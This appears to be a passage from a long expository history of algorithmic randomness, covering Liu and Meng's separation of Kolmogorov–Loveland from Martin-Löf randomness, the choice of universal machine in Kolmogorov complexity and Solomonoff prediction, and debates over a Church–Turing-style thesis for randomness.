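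In both cases, the larger of the two capitals grows by a factor of at least 3/2 in each completed stage. If x is not Martin-Löf random, every stage is completed, and after n stages one of the gamblers has at least (3/2)^n times the starting capital. The lead may change from stage to stage, but at least one of the gamblers must gain without bound.

The gambler must be able to skip a bit and return to it, because Petrović also proved that no computable encoding does the same for gamblers who bet from left to right, even when their strategies are allowed to be undefined on some strings.

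### A check that comes too late for a bet

Liu and Meng disproved the conjecture the following month. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to help construct the probability distribution at the centre of the proof and to develop the argument.

Their construction relies on the difference between checking a pattern and betting on it, which can be illustrated with three bits. If three fair coins are tossed and the result is kept only when the number of ones is even, the possible results are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally likely. Any two of the bits behave like independent fair tosses, but together they determine the third. A gambler who knows this can read two bits without betting, stake everything on the last, and double their capital. Someone who learns the rule only after reading all three bits can check that it holds, but can no longer bet on it.

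Such a condition, which fixes whether the number of ones among certain bits is even or odd, is called a parity equation. Liu and Meng choose infinitely many disjoint finite blocks of positions and impose a system of parity equations on each block. They then pick a random solution for each block and toss a fair coin for every position outside the blocks. The solutions of a system of r independent equations together have fair-coin measure 2^-r.

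#### How one test catches all the sequences

We can build the test without knowing the right equations in advance. To list level m, we run all programs. Whenever a program of d bits prints a system of at least 2d + m + 1 independent equations, we add every sequence that satisfies the system. There are 2^d programs of length d, and each adds a measure of at most 2^-(2d+m+1). Together they add at most 2^-(d+m+1), and the sum over all lengths d is at most 2^-m, as a Martin-Löf test requires.

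For example, if a 400-bit program prints a system of 1,000 equations, every sequence that satisfies the system lies in levels 1 to 199. Liu and Meng choose the system for the jth block so that its description is short enough for level j. The resulting sequences satisfy every system, so they lie in every level and are not Martin-Löf random.

#### Why the gamblers fail

A gambler must identify the equations before reading all the bits they determine. Liu and Meng make this difficult by choosing each system from a very long list. For a system of r equations, they take a pool of r^8 positions and a list of r^24 candidates. Each candidate consists of a block of r² positions from the pool and a set of equations on that block. If r is 1,000, the pool has 10^24 positions, each block has a million, and about 240 bits are enough to give a candidate's number on the list. The number of bits grows only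 like log r, so choosing r large enough keeps the description short compared with the number of equations.

The proof also needs a limit on the stakes. Liu and Meng show that we can replace any computable gambler with a more cautious one who reads the same positions, wins on every sequence the original wins on, and stakes fractions of the capital whose squares add up to at most 1/2. For example, the gambler from the account of Ville's work always stakes half of the current capital on 1. Their scaling changes these stakes to 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on. On a sequence of ones, the original capital after n bits is (3/2)^n and the scaled capital is 1 + n/4, and both grow without bound.

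Because of this limit, the fractions that a cautious gambler stakes over the whole pool add up to at most √(r^8/2), or about 0.7r⁴. Each position belongs to at most a share 2/r^6 of the candidate blocks, so the fractions staked inside a block add up to at most √2/r² on average over the candidates. For r = 1,000 this is about 1.4 millionths, so even a gambler who wins every bet in such a block gains almost nothing.

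The gambler has an advantage only when the equations and the bits already read determine the next bit; otherwise it is a fair coin toss. The proof arranges the pool so that each strategy under consideration very probably either leaves a fixed fraction of it unread or reads all of it. In the first case, for most candidates, the equations never determine a bit before the gambler reads it. In the second, some bits are determined in advance, but the stakes on them are tiny on average.

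Gamblers can also move back and forth between blocks and use what they find in one to bet on another. Liu and Meng allow for this by choosing the jth system to work against the first j strategies at once, with errors small enough that their sum over all the blocks is finite. Then, with probability one, the fractions each strategy stakes on determined bits have a finite sum. If this sum is a, winning all these bets multiplies the capital by at most e^a. The limit on the squares of the stakes also keeps the gains on the fair bits bounded.

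There are only countably many computable strategies, so with probability one they all fail and the sequence is Kolmogorov–Loveland random. The sequence also fails the test described above, so Martin-Löf randomness is strictly stronger.

There need not be an algorithm that prints the chosen systems in order, even though each has a short description. The construction uses a list of all computable strategies defined on every string, and no algorithm can produce this list. A gambler who could compute the equations block by block could read all but the last determined bit in each block, bet everything on that bit, and double their capital every time.

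Petrović had used similar conditions in a 2025 paper. He considered sets of arbitrarily small measure that an algorithm can list, and in each set he found a sequence on which no strategy gains more than a fixed amount that depends on the strategy. But different sets might require different sequences, and a counterexample to the conjecture has to lie in every level of a single test. Liu and Meng constructed such a sequence by putting conditions on infinitely many separate blocks.

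### How the two theorems fit together

Let x be one of Liu and Meng's sequences. No computable gambler gains without bound by betting on x, but Petrović's two gamblers can beat every encoding of x. This is possible because the encodings contain bits that x does not. When the richer gambler skips a bit of an encoding, the bit's two possible values lead to different positions, and the gambler can explore one branch before finding out whether the path took it. In x, the next bit is in the same place whatever the skipped bit was. The poorer gambler's winning bets are on an abandoned branch, which is not part of x.

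Together the theorems show that Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness lacks a property that mathematicians want from a definition of randomness. Zaffora Blando lists several such properties, following the logician Jason Rute. The one missing here is that if a computable procedure turns fair coin tosses into fair coin tosses, every random output should come from some random input. Decoding is such a procedure. The sequence x is Kolmogorov–Loveland random, but everything that decodes to x is an encoding of x, and none of these encodings is Kolmogorov–Loveland random.

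*Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* (2012) had already pointed in the same direction. It extended Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from fair coins to all computable probability distributions and found that the natural extension is Martin-Löf randomness. Liu and Meng's theorem shows that this extension is stricter than the original definition even for a fair coin.

Petrović presents his theorem as an argument against Schnorr, since it characterises Martin-Löf randomness by gamblers who can compute every stake. Buss and Minnes had already given such a characterisation in 2013, using computable strategies that make random choices. But Schnorr was asking what a gambler could discover by computable betting on the sequence itself. Liu and Meng's theorem supports Schnorr here, because their sequences fail a Martin-Löf test and yet no computable gambler can get arbitrarily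 rich by betting on their bits, whatever the order.

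## 1965 to 2026: the choice of universal machine

The choice of universal machine affects the complexity of a single string but not which sequences are Martin-Löf random, so it has no bearing on Schnorr's dispute with Martin-Löf. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits, but he did not explain how to recognise one. Since then, several people have tried to single out a best machine, while others have argued that enough data makes the choice harmless.

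### Two machines that rank two strings differently

Toss a fair coin 1,000 times and call the result s. Let t be the string of 1,000 zeros. Suppose that on U, a universal machine for prefix complexity, the shortest program for s has 1,000 bits and the shortest program for t has 50. Now build a machine V that follows two rules:

- Given the program 0, V prints s.
- Given 1 followed by a program p, V does what U does on p.

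Like the earlier machines of this kind, V is universal. The complexities are:

| String | On U | On V |
|---|---|---|
| s, the coin tosses | 1,000 | 1 |
| t, the zeros | 50 | 51 |

The zeros (t) are simpler by 950 bits on U, but the coin tosses (s) are simpler by 50 bits on V. If we give each string x the prior weight 2^-K(x), the odds favour t by 2^950 to 1 (about 10^286 to 1) on U and favour s by 2^50 to 1 (about 10^15 to 1) on V. Changing from U to V therefore multiplies the odds in favour of s by 2^1000. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) starts from a similar example with a million coin tosses, whose probability rises from about 2^-1,000,000 to more than 1/2.

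Every string other than s needs exactly one more bit on V than on U. This includes s followed by a single zero, so the advantage s has on V does not extend to similar strings.

Whether V is a cheat depends on when somebody builds it. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, discuss a rule for rejecting the hypothesis that a coin is fair. If an event has complexity C and probability p, its effective p-value is 2^C × p. The factor 2^C allows for the roughly 2^C events that are at least as simple, any of which would also have looked suspicious. For s, the rule gives 2^1000 × 2^-1000 = 1 on U, which is no evidence against fairness, and 2 × 2^-1000 = 2^-999 on V, which is overwhelming evidence against it.

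The second answer is right if somebody published the design of V before the tosses, because the design then contained a correct prediction of all 1,000 bits. The answer is worthless if somebody built V afterwards, even though V is the same universal machine in both cases. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using a particular complexity function as a standard of statistical proof in court, since a difference of a few dozen bits changes the p-value by a factor of billions.

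### Which claims survive a change of machine

For any two universal machines U and V there are constants a and b such that, for every string x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + a and K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + b.

The machine constant is the larger of the two. In the example, a is 1 and b is 999.

Suppose that x is more complex than y by g bits on U. On V, the complexity of x is at least K_U(x) − b and that of y is at most K_U(y) + a, so

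K_V(x) − K_V(y) ≥ g − (a + b).

The ranking therefore stays the same if g is greater than a + b, which is guaranteed when g is more than twice the machine constant. In the example, g is 950 and a + b is 1,000, so the gap can fall to −50, and it does. On V, a patternless string of 10,000 bits would still be far more complex than the zeros.

A smaller gap between the complexity values that two universal machines assign does not guarantee that either machine ranks strings intuitively. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine designed to make a row of n zeros more complex than any other string of length n.

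Limiting rates do not depend on the choice of universal machine, because the difference in complexity between two such machines, divided by the length of the string, tends to zero as the length grows. If every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the others form a Martin-Löf random sequence, the complexity K of the first n bits, divided by n, tends to 1/2 on every universal machine.

Claims that a quantity stays within some constant also remain true when the universal machine changes. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) notes that in the incompressibility condition for Martin-Löf randomness, only the size of the constant depends on the machine.

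Many definitions instead use a sum over all strings, Σ 2^-K(x) f(x), for some function f. If f is never negative, changing from U to V multiplies each term, and therefore the whole sum, by a factor between 2^-a and 2^b. The choice of machine therefore affects the sum's value but not whether it is finite. If f can be negative, the sign can also change. Let f be 1 at t, −1 at s and 0 elsewhere. On U the sum is 2^-50 − 2^-1000, which is positive, and on V it is 2^-51 − 1/2, which is negative. Which of two options has the higher weighted average can therefore depend on the machine.

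Most theorems about complexity remain true if we add a constant to the complexity function. Some need a more careful statement. For example, Bauwens and colleagues note that the usual proof that complexity is not computable also shows that no computable function stays within a constant of it. A few facts do depend on the machine. For example, some universal machines give every string an even plain complexity, and others an odd one.

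Muchnik and Positselsky found a less trivial case for prefix complexity. Suppose an algorithm must determine whether a program halts by using answers to questions of the form "is K(x) at most n?", and must list in advance all its questions and its conclusion for each possible set of answers. Whether any algorithm can solve the halting problem in this way depends on the universal machine.

### Very small machines and short interpreters

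Levin tried to choose a specific universal machine in 1977. He objected that constants of hundreds of bits are too large when complexity appears in an exponent, as in the prior weight 2^-K, and thought that a practical constant could be only tens of bits. He described a concrete way of measuring complexity and guessed that one version of it would agree with other natural methods to within tens of bits. He wrote that reducing the constant to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of "naturalness". Bauwens and colleagues report that nobody seems to have since used his machine or the one that Chaitin later based on the programming language LISP.

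The best-known small machine runs binary lambda calculus, a language that the computer scientist John Tromp invented in 2004 and described in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006). Lambda calculus has only two operations, defining a function and applying one expression to another. In Tromp's code, 00 starts a function and 01 starts an application. A variable is a row of ones followed by a 0, and the number of ones corresponds to the surrounding function it belongs to. The function that returns its input is therefore 0010.

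Tromp's universal machine, written in its own language, has 232 bits. His page on the language, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, lists programs that prove the following upper bounds on plain complexity:

| Object | Bits |
|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | n + 4 |
| Any string of n bits, written twice | n + 66 |
| 65,536 ones | 55 |
| The infinite sequence that marks the prime numbers | 167 |

The file compressors gzip and bzip2 compress the 65,536 ones to 344 and 352 bits. But these programs do not show which of the two twenty-bit strings from the start of this history is simpler. Copying gives an upper bound of 24 bits for both the string of zeros and the coin-flip string. To show that the zeros are simpler, one would have to find a program of at most 23 bits for them and prove that no program as short produces the coin-flip string.

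A small machine has no room for a long hidden string, so a 232-bit design cannot contain the 1,000 patternless bits of s. But the 232 bits are measured in binary lambda calculus, and the design of V would be short too in a language with s built in. Smallness is therefore a reason to prefer Tromp's machine only if one already accepts his language, or one close to it, as the measure.

Another proposal is to look for a group of programming languages that each have a short interpreter for every other. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains the constant as the length of a LISP program that interprets the other language. If natural programming languages have short interpreters for each other, they will give roughly the same complexities.

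The known interpreters are not very short. Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, is 829 bits long, enough to change prior odds by a factor of more than 10^249. He wrote it in a version of his own language that reads bytes. Bauwens and colleagues recall that on early home computers an interpreter for a language such as Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. They offer this as a rough analogy, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

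These are upper bounds, since somebody may find shorter interpreters, but some reach the "tens of thousands" of bits that Kolmogorov thought reasonable machines would avoid. For a novel with a complexity of three million bits, an uncertainty of 100,000 bits is about 3 percent, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would still be meaningful, but much less precise than he supposed.

### Müller's random walk among machines

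Müller saw that machines like U and V differ in how many bits they need to simulate each other. V can run U's programs after reading a single bit, whereas U needs roughly 1,000 bits to run V's, because its input must supply s. He hoped to use this difference to give unnatural machines a low weight.

His method is a random walk on the universal machines. At each step, a coin toss fixes the machine's first input bit, which turns it into another machine. If only one of the two possible results is universal, the walk goes to that one. For example, fixing V's first bit as 1 gives U, and fixing it as 0 gives a machine that can only print s. The second machine is not universal, so the walk always goes from V to U. The walk should rarely visit machines that are hard to imitate.

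If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would be the weights. Using them to average the probability of a string over all machines would then give a value that does not depend on any one machine.

Müller proved that the walk never settles down. He constructed universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where M_i looks at its next i input bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into a fixed universal machine, and otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). The walk leaves the chain at M_i with probability only 2^-i, so the probability that it never leaves is

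1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × ...,

which is about 0.289. A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 29 percent chance of never coming back. Since every universal machine can reach every other, it follows that the share of time spent at each machine tends to zero.

Some smaller sets of machines do give a stable walk. In Müller's example, every machine in the set goes back to imitating U whenever a particular word appears in its input. But somebody has to choose the set, and Müller proved that no choice is uniquely natural, because we can rename the outputs.

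For every machine M, let M* be the machine that prints t where M prints s and s where M prints t, and otherwise does the same as M. If M can run N's programs after a prefix r, then M* can run N*'s programs after the same prefix. The interpreters therefore keep their lengths, and the steps of the walk keep their probabilities. But on U*, the coin tosses have complexity 50 and the zeros have complexity 1,000. No criterion based only on how easily machines imitate one another can rank U above U*. Short interpreters also cannot justify preferring a group of natural languages, because the versions with s and t swapped can interpret one another just as briefly.

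Müller compares renaming to a physicist's choice of whether to list the particles' positions or velocities first when recording the state of a gas. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail, but his argument covers only criteria that treat all strings alike. We could add a rule that a string of zeros is simple, but this assumes part of the ranking that complexity was meant to provide.

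Rathmanner and Hutter, who defend Solomonoff's theory in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), call the choice of machine an outstanding problem. They observe that this choice is equivalent to choosing a code for the machines that the universal machine imitates, and they think it is easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is. Framing the choice this way may well help people agree, but it does not answer Müller, because an agreed code for machines still leaves open how to write the objects of interest as strings.

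### Are some complexity functions more optimal?

Bauwens and colleagues ask whether a stricter definition would reduce the number of candidates. Kolmogorov required only that a machine be optimal, meaning that its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Solomonoff required it to be universal, meaning that it can simulate any other machine when a fixed prefix is added to that machine's programs. Every universal machine is optimal, but the converse is false. For example, we can put 1 or 01 in front of each program of a universal machine so that every program has an even length. A machine that accepts only these padded programs is still optimal, but no fixed prefix lets it simulate a machine that accepts programs of every length.

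The stricter requirement makes no difference to plain complexity. For every optimal machine D, some universal machine gives each string the same complexity as D does. To prove this, note that we can describe a program that begins with d zeros by giving d and the remaining bits, which saves nearly d bits. For large enough d, this description yields a shorter program for the same output, so no shortest program for D begins with d zeros. We can then modify D to run a universal machine on the rest of any input that begins with d zeros. The modified machine is universal, and if d is large enough, the change affects no string's complexity. Bauwens and colleagues prove the same for prefix complexity.

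They also show how to build a machine for which the constants in chosen theorems are small. Suppose we want the complexity of A(x) to exceed that of x by at most one bit, for some algorithm A. Starting from an optimal machine U, we define a new machine W by

W(1p) = U(p) and W(0p) = A(W(p)).

The first rule raises complexities by at most one bit, and the second gives the result we wanted. With ten-bit prefixes, the same method works for a hundred algorithms at once. The purpose is to get explicit numbers from proofs in combinatorics, and any optimal machine will do for that. But if A always prints s, then W makes s simple much as V does, so small constants are not evidence that a machine is natural.

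### What the choice costs a predictor

Solomonoff's theory of prediction handles the problem better because it concerns a growing body of data. If a program of d bits makes U print an infinite sequence z, the Solomonoff prior P gives every beginning of z a probability of at least 2^-d. Suppose we predict z by always guessing the bit that P makes more likely. Whenever we are wrong, the actual bit had at most half of the probability, so the probability P gives to the data falls by at least half. After d + 1 wrong guesses it would be below 2^-d, which is impossible, so we make at most d mistakes in the whole infinite sequence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a slightly weaker limit of about 1.4d.

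For random data, suppose that U needs a prefix of d bits to generate data from a computable probability distribution μ. Then P(x) is at least 2^-d μ(x) for every string x. Sterkenburg measures a predictor's loss by −log₂ of the probability that it gave to what happened. The inequality implies that the loss from using P never exceeds the loss from using μ itself by more than d bits. The squared difference between two probabilities for the next bit is at most (ln 2)/2 times the expected extra loss, which leads to Solomonoff's bound:

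expected sum of (P's probability − μ's probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) d ≈ 0.35d.

If another machine needs 1,000 more bits to produce the same data, d rises by 1,000. The limit on mistakes for a computable sequence then rises by 1,000, and the limit on the squared errors for random data rises by about 347. Allowing 1,000 more mistakes adds only one per thousand predictions over a million bits, but over the first 1,000 bits the limit guarantees nothing, because no predictor can make more than 1,000 mistakes there.

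The choice of machine can cause 1,000 wrong predictions. Consider a machine that, for each i from 0 to 999, prints i zeros, then a 1, then zeros forever when its input is i ones followed by a 0. If the input starts with 1,000 ones, the machine runs U on the rest. Suppose the data are all zeros. Before the first bit, the input 0 gives probability 1/2 to the prediction that the first bit is 1. The predictions that it is 0 have a total probability slightly below 1/2, because U sometimes prints a 1 first. So the predictor guesses 1 and is wrong. The same happens at each of the next 999 bits, after which it predicts as it would with U.

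A defender can reply that the extra loss from using one universal machine instead of another is finite, however much data there is. A predictor based on a badly chosen universal machine eventually recovers, whereas by Putnam's argument every computable predictor fails forever on some computable sequence.

But we cannot compute how long the recovery takes, even though the total error is small. Leike shows that, on a computable sequence, the doubt P leaves about the next bit tends to zero more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

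### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that defenders of Solomonoff's method answer its two best-known problems in ways that conflict. The first problem is that predictions depend on the machine. Defenders answer that if the data come from a computable distribution, the predictions from any two machines almost certainly converge to the true probabilities and so to each other. The second problem is that the predictions are not computable. Defenders answer that we can approximate them, for instance by running only programs up to a certain length for a limited number of steps. Neth's objection is that computable approximations need not converge.

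Putnam's argument shows why. Let A be any computable predictor, and let z be the computable sequence that Putnam constructs against it. A never gives the next bit of z a probability of more than 50 percent. Let B be a predictor that gives half of its prior probability to z and the other half to A's predictions. After ten bits of z, B gives the next bit a probability of more than 99.9 percent, and this probability tends to 1. Both predictors are computable, but their predictions never converge when they are given the same bits of z.

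Sterkenburg argues that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method for some choice of universal machine and limits on its running time. A defender who objects that A and B are not good approximations would therefore need to separate natural machines from what Neth calls "gruesome" ones. That would directly solve the problem of choosing a machine, and the appeal to convergence would no longer be necessary.

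More computing time does not remove the dilemma either. For any particular question, an approximation approaches the right answer as it runs, but a predictor must give its prediction before the next bit arrives. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it; otherwise, we cannot use the method. The approximations also need not improve steadily, since Leike and Hutter proved that the predictions, unlike the prior, are not lower semicomputable.

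### What the prior assumes

Sterkenburg himself thinks that choosing a universal machine means choosing a prior, as any user of Bayes's rule must. We can write the Solomonoff prior for each machine as a weighted average of all the distributions that machines produce from random input, and a change of machine changes only the weights. Anyone who uses one of these priors assumes that some machine with random input generated the data. Each prior also gives higher probability to particular kinds of data. The prior for V, for example, gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

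Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his theory could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for methods of prediction. On this view it resembles an ideal of rationality, which people can approach but never meet. Sterkenburg objects that there are infinitely many such standards, one for each universal machine, and that the convergence theorems support them all equally. A reason to approximate one rather than another must come from elsewhere, and it will look much like an argument for a particular prior. Without such a reason, he thinks little follows from the theory beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

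Sterkenburg applies this to a study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. He thinks this may help explain why such networks learn well from real data. But he sees no use in treating the compressor as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity, because any computable predictor favours strings that have short descriptions in some code. One still has to ask which kinds of data suit the compressor's code.

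Defenders can accept that the machine is a prior and still argue that universal priors are unusually safe. Predicting with V instead of U loses at most one bit in total on any data, while predicting with U instead of V loses about 999 bits if the data are s.

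## 1966 to 2026: what the agreement is evidence for

Definitions based on tests, betting and incompressibility pick out the same infinite sequences, whichever universal machine we use. Many mathematicians have taken this as a sign that Martin-Löf found the right definition of randomness. Delahaye (1991) stated this view explicitly in *Le concept de suite aléatoire et la thèse de Church*. The claim, now usually called the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, is that a sequence is random in the intuitive sense exactly when it is Martin-Löf random. The thesis is about a mathematical concept and leaves open whether coins or atoms ever produce such sequences.

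Nobody can prove the thesis, because one side of it is informal, but Delahaye points out that mathematics can refute such claims and has done so before. In 1966 Martin-Löf reported Kolmogorov's thesis that maximal complexity adequately formalises the intuitive notion of randomness for finite strings. The obvious extension to infinite sequences, using plain complexity, fails because no sequence satisfies it. Church's version of von Mises's collectives was too permissive, since it admits Ville's one-sided sequences.

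### The argument from confluence

Delahaye's model is the Church–Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could calculate with pencil and paper by following fixed rules, without insight or ingenuity. In 1936 Church proposed two definitions of these functions, one using recursion and the other lambda calculus, which he and his student Stephen Kleene had proved equivalent. Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, quotes both men about this equivalence. Church thought that the agreement of two such different definitions strengthened the case for them. Kleene, writing in 1952 when more definitions were available, called it "a strong indication that this class is fundamental". The logician Robin Gandy later called such agreement confluence.

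Delahaye explains that confluence might count as evidence because, if one definition had missed some calculable functions, a definition built by a completely different method would be unlikely to miss exactly the same ones. Dozens of definitions of the computable functions now agree, and it is hard to believe they are all wrong in the same way. In 1987, Kolmogorov and Uspensky used the agreement of tests, betting and incompressibility to argue for Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, and Delahaye does the same.

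Even for computability, the agreement between definitions did not persuade everyone. Kurt Gödel told Church that defining computability with lambda calculus was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel introduced the recursive functions in his 1934 lectures, but he doubted that they included every possible recursion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), he seems to have accepted the thesis only after Turing described an idealised human calculator and defined a machine to match.

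### Agreement on the wrong class

Delahaye himself warns that agreement between definitions does not by itself establish either thesis. The primitive recursive functions also have dozens of equivalent definitions, but they leave out some functions that we can calculate. If we list the primitive recursive functions of one number as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one such function is g(n) = f_n(n) + 1. We can calculate g, but it differs from each f_n at n, so it is not primitive recursive.

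The same trick does not work on a list of all programs, because program n may run forever on input n and so produce no output to add 1 to. Delahaye reports that this convinced Kleene of Church's thesis in 1934.

In another example from Delahaye's history, this time about randomness itself, Borel's condition on block frequencies and Popper's selection rules define exactly the same sequences. In 1988 O'Connor showed that these are also the sequences that no finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can predict. Yet they include Champernowne's sequence, which a simple program can generate. The definitions agree because each rules out only sequences with patterns that a machine with fixed memory could find.

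### Rivals with the same support

Zaffora Blando objects that other definitions of randomness show the same agreement as Martin-Löf's. Schnorr randomness also has equivalent versions in terms of tests, betting and compression, and so does Kurtz randomness, a weaker notion that Stuart Kurtz studied in 1981. A sequence is Kurtz random if it lies in every set of measure one that an algorithm can describe by listing strings. To succeed in the betting version, the gambler must keep the capital above a computable, unbounded function h(n) at every n, whereas Schnorr's gambler need only reach h(n) infinitely often. Zaffora Blando suggests that Martin-Löf's definition looked special mainly because it was the first known to have all three versions.

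The same agreement supports stricter definitions of randomness, and proving it takes almost no extra work. Suppose every algorithm can use an oracle that correctly determines whether any given program halts. The proof of the Levin–Schnorr theorem lists the strings that have short programs, bounds their measure by Kraft's inequality, and turns a test back into a machine. Each step builds one algorithm from another, and still works when the algorithms use the oracle. The theorem then becomes an equivalence between 2-randomness and incompressibility by programs that use the oracle. Schnorr's theorem on betting carries over in the same way. More powerful oracles give still stricter definitions, so tests, betting and compression agree on infinitely many classes.

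Christopher Porter, who wrote the survey with Franklin, argued in 2021 that the equivalence theorems are therefore no evidence that a definition captures the intuitive concept. He explained them instead as cases of what he calls schematic equivalence. The example of halting questions suggests how this works. "No test rejects it", "no gambler beats it" and "no program shortens it" are schemas that leave open how much computing power to allow. If we choose the computing power in corresponding ways for all three, the resulting definitions coincide. This explains why the many definitions belong to one subject, and why it is worth looking for the other versions of a new definition stated in only one of these forms, but it gives no reason to prefer one amount of computing power to another.

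The history only partly supports the reply that people who started from different ideas independently settled on the same notion of randomness. Someone who starts from gambling would naturally choose strategies that the gambler can compute, which gives the weaker notion of computable randomness. If the definition uses plain complexity, no sequence is random. The definitions agree only after we allow lower semicomputable strategies and require programs to mark their own ends.

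The second change is fairly good evidence, because Chaitin had a separate reason for wanting such programs, which was to recover the laws of Shannon's information theory. The first change is poor evidence, because Schnorr, who proved the theorem, thought that nobody could bet in that way. Delahaye hoped in 1991 that more definitions would turn out to be equivalent to Martin-Löf's. Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness was a leading candidate until Liu and Meng proved that it is weaker than Martin-Löf randomness.

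### Which intuition?

Anyone who claims that one definition captures the intuitive concept must say what that concept is. Porter (2012), in *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness*, calls this the Justificatory Challenge, which requires an account precise enough to rule out the rival definitions. Ordinary usage doesn't help much, because we call events random when they are haphazard, unpredictable or due to chance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chance treats as three distinct notions.

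A 2008 proposal by Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein, which Zaffora Blando examines, illustrates the difficulty. They objected that some Martin-Löf random sequences, such as the digits of Chaitin's Ω, are too close to being computable, because an algorithm can guess each digit and reach the correct one after finitely many revisions. They preferred weak 2-randomness, which lies between Martin-Löf randomness and 2-randomness and excludes every sequence that can be guessed this way.

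They supported it with a game. A learner reads an unknown sequence bit by bit and answers after each bit whether it seems to be a particular sequence x. The learner recognises x if it answers yes infinitely often on x and the set of all sequences on which it answers yes infinitely often has measure zero.

A computable learner can recognise Ω. It runs all programs in rounds to improve its estimate of Ω, and answers yes whenever the bits it has read match the current estimate for more places than ever before. If the sequence is Ω, the learner answers yes infinitely often. Any other sequence differs from Ω at some bit, and once the estimate is correct up to and including that bit, the match can never extend that far, so the learner answers yes only finitely often.

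Osherson and Weinstein proved that the weakly 2-random sequences are exactly those that no computable learner recognises. They also considered a stricter rule, under which the learner must answer yes every time from some point on, and the unrecognisable sequences are then the Kurtz random ones. Zaffora Blando thinks the stricter rule may be the more natural account of learning, because the first lets the learner change its mind forever. The idea that a random sequence should be unrecognisable thus supports either a stricter definition than Martin-Löf's or a much weaker one, depending on the choice of rule, about which few people have any intuition. Zaffora Blando concludes that several definitions are legitimate.

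Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, accepts that confluence provides some evidence of the kind that supports the Church–Turing thesis. But when she compares definitions on three desirable properties of random sequences, Martin-Löf's is not clearly the best. One relevant property is computational weakness. We would not expect a random sequence to help solve problems, but an algorithm that can read Ω, which is Martin-Löf random, can decide which programs halt.

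Porter concludes that no definition both gives a definite collection of random sequences and captures everything mathematicians have found significant about randomness. He calls this the No-Thesis Thesis.

### Randomness and derivatives

If we cannot choose between definitions by intuition, we need another criterion. Porter's *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) proposes judging a definition by whether it captures a notion of "almost everywhere typicality". Many classical theorems hold at almost every point, meaning everywhere outside a set of measure zero. For such a theorem, we can ask which points are random enough for it to hold.

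For example, Henri Lebesgue proved that a function that never decreases has a derivative at almost every point. Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and André Nies found the matching definition of randomness in a 2016 paper. The binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 are computably random exactly when every computable function that never decreases has a derivative at that number.

Slopes and betting are connected because the average slope of a function over an interval is the average of its slopes over the two halves, which is Ville's fairness equation. If d(x) is the slope over the interval of numbers whose digits begin with x, then d is a martingale.

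The gambler who always stakes half of the current capital on 1 corresponds to a function f that rises from 0 to 1, with a quarter of the rise over the left half of the interval and three quarters over the right half. Within each half, f splits its rise in the same ratio, and so on. The slopes over the two halves are 1/2 and 3/2, which are the gambler's capitals after a zero and after a one. The number 6/7 has the binary digits 110110110..., and each block 110 multiplies the capital by 9/8. The slopes over smaller and smaller intervals around 6/7 therefore grow without bound, so f has no derivative there.

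A function can also lack a derivative at a point because its slopes keep rising and falling, say from below 1 to above 2 and back. A gambler can start copying d's bets when the slope is below 1 and stop when it passes 2. Each round more than doubles the gambler's money. The full proof must also cover intervals that do not come from binary digits.

Martin-Löf randomness corresponds to a larger class of functions, those of bounded variation, whose total movement up and down is finite. A number is Martin-Löf random exactly when every computable function of this kind has a derivative at that number, a result that goes back to Osvald Demuth's work in 1975. Each such function is the difference of two functions that never decrease, but those two functions may not be computable, so the theorem about computable randomness does not apply to them. Pathak, Rojas and Simpson linked Schnorr randomness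 to another of Lebesgue's theorems on differentiation.

By this standard, each definition is right for its own theorem. Porter's dissertation calls this the calibrative role of randomness, because the definitions measure how much randomness a theorem needs. Landsman (2023), in *Typical = random*, suggests that replacing "almost every point" with "every random point" may be the essence of the subject. He works with a generalised form of Martin-Löf's definition but accepts that there is no single concept of randomness.

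Porter's standard is too generous if matching one theorem is enough to meet it. A differentiation theorem that Kenshi Miyabe published in 2013 characterises Kurtz randomness, but in some Kurtz random sequences the proportion of ones does not converge to 1/2. Such a sequence can be built in stages. Kurtz's definition uses only countably many sets of measure one, so they can be numbered. Stage n extends the string built so far until all its continuations lie in the nth set, which is possible because a set of measure one contains continuations of every string. It then adds zeros until fewer than a tenth of the bits are ones. The resulting sequence lies in every set, so it is Kurtz random, but its proportion of ones falls below 1/10 again and again, and few people would accept it as a record of fair coin tosses.

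### The comparison with computability

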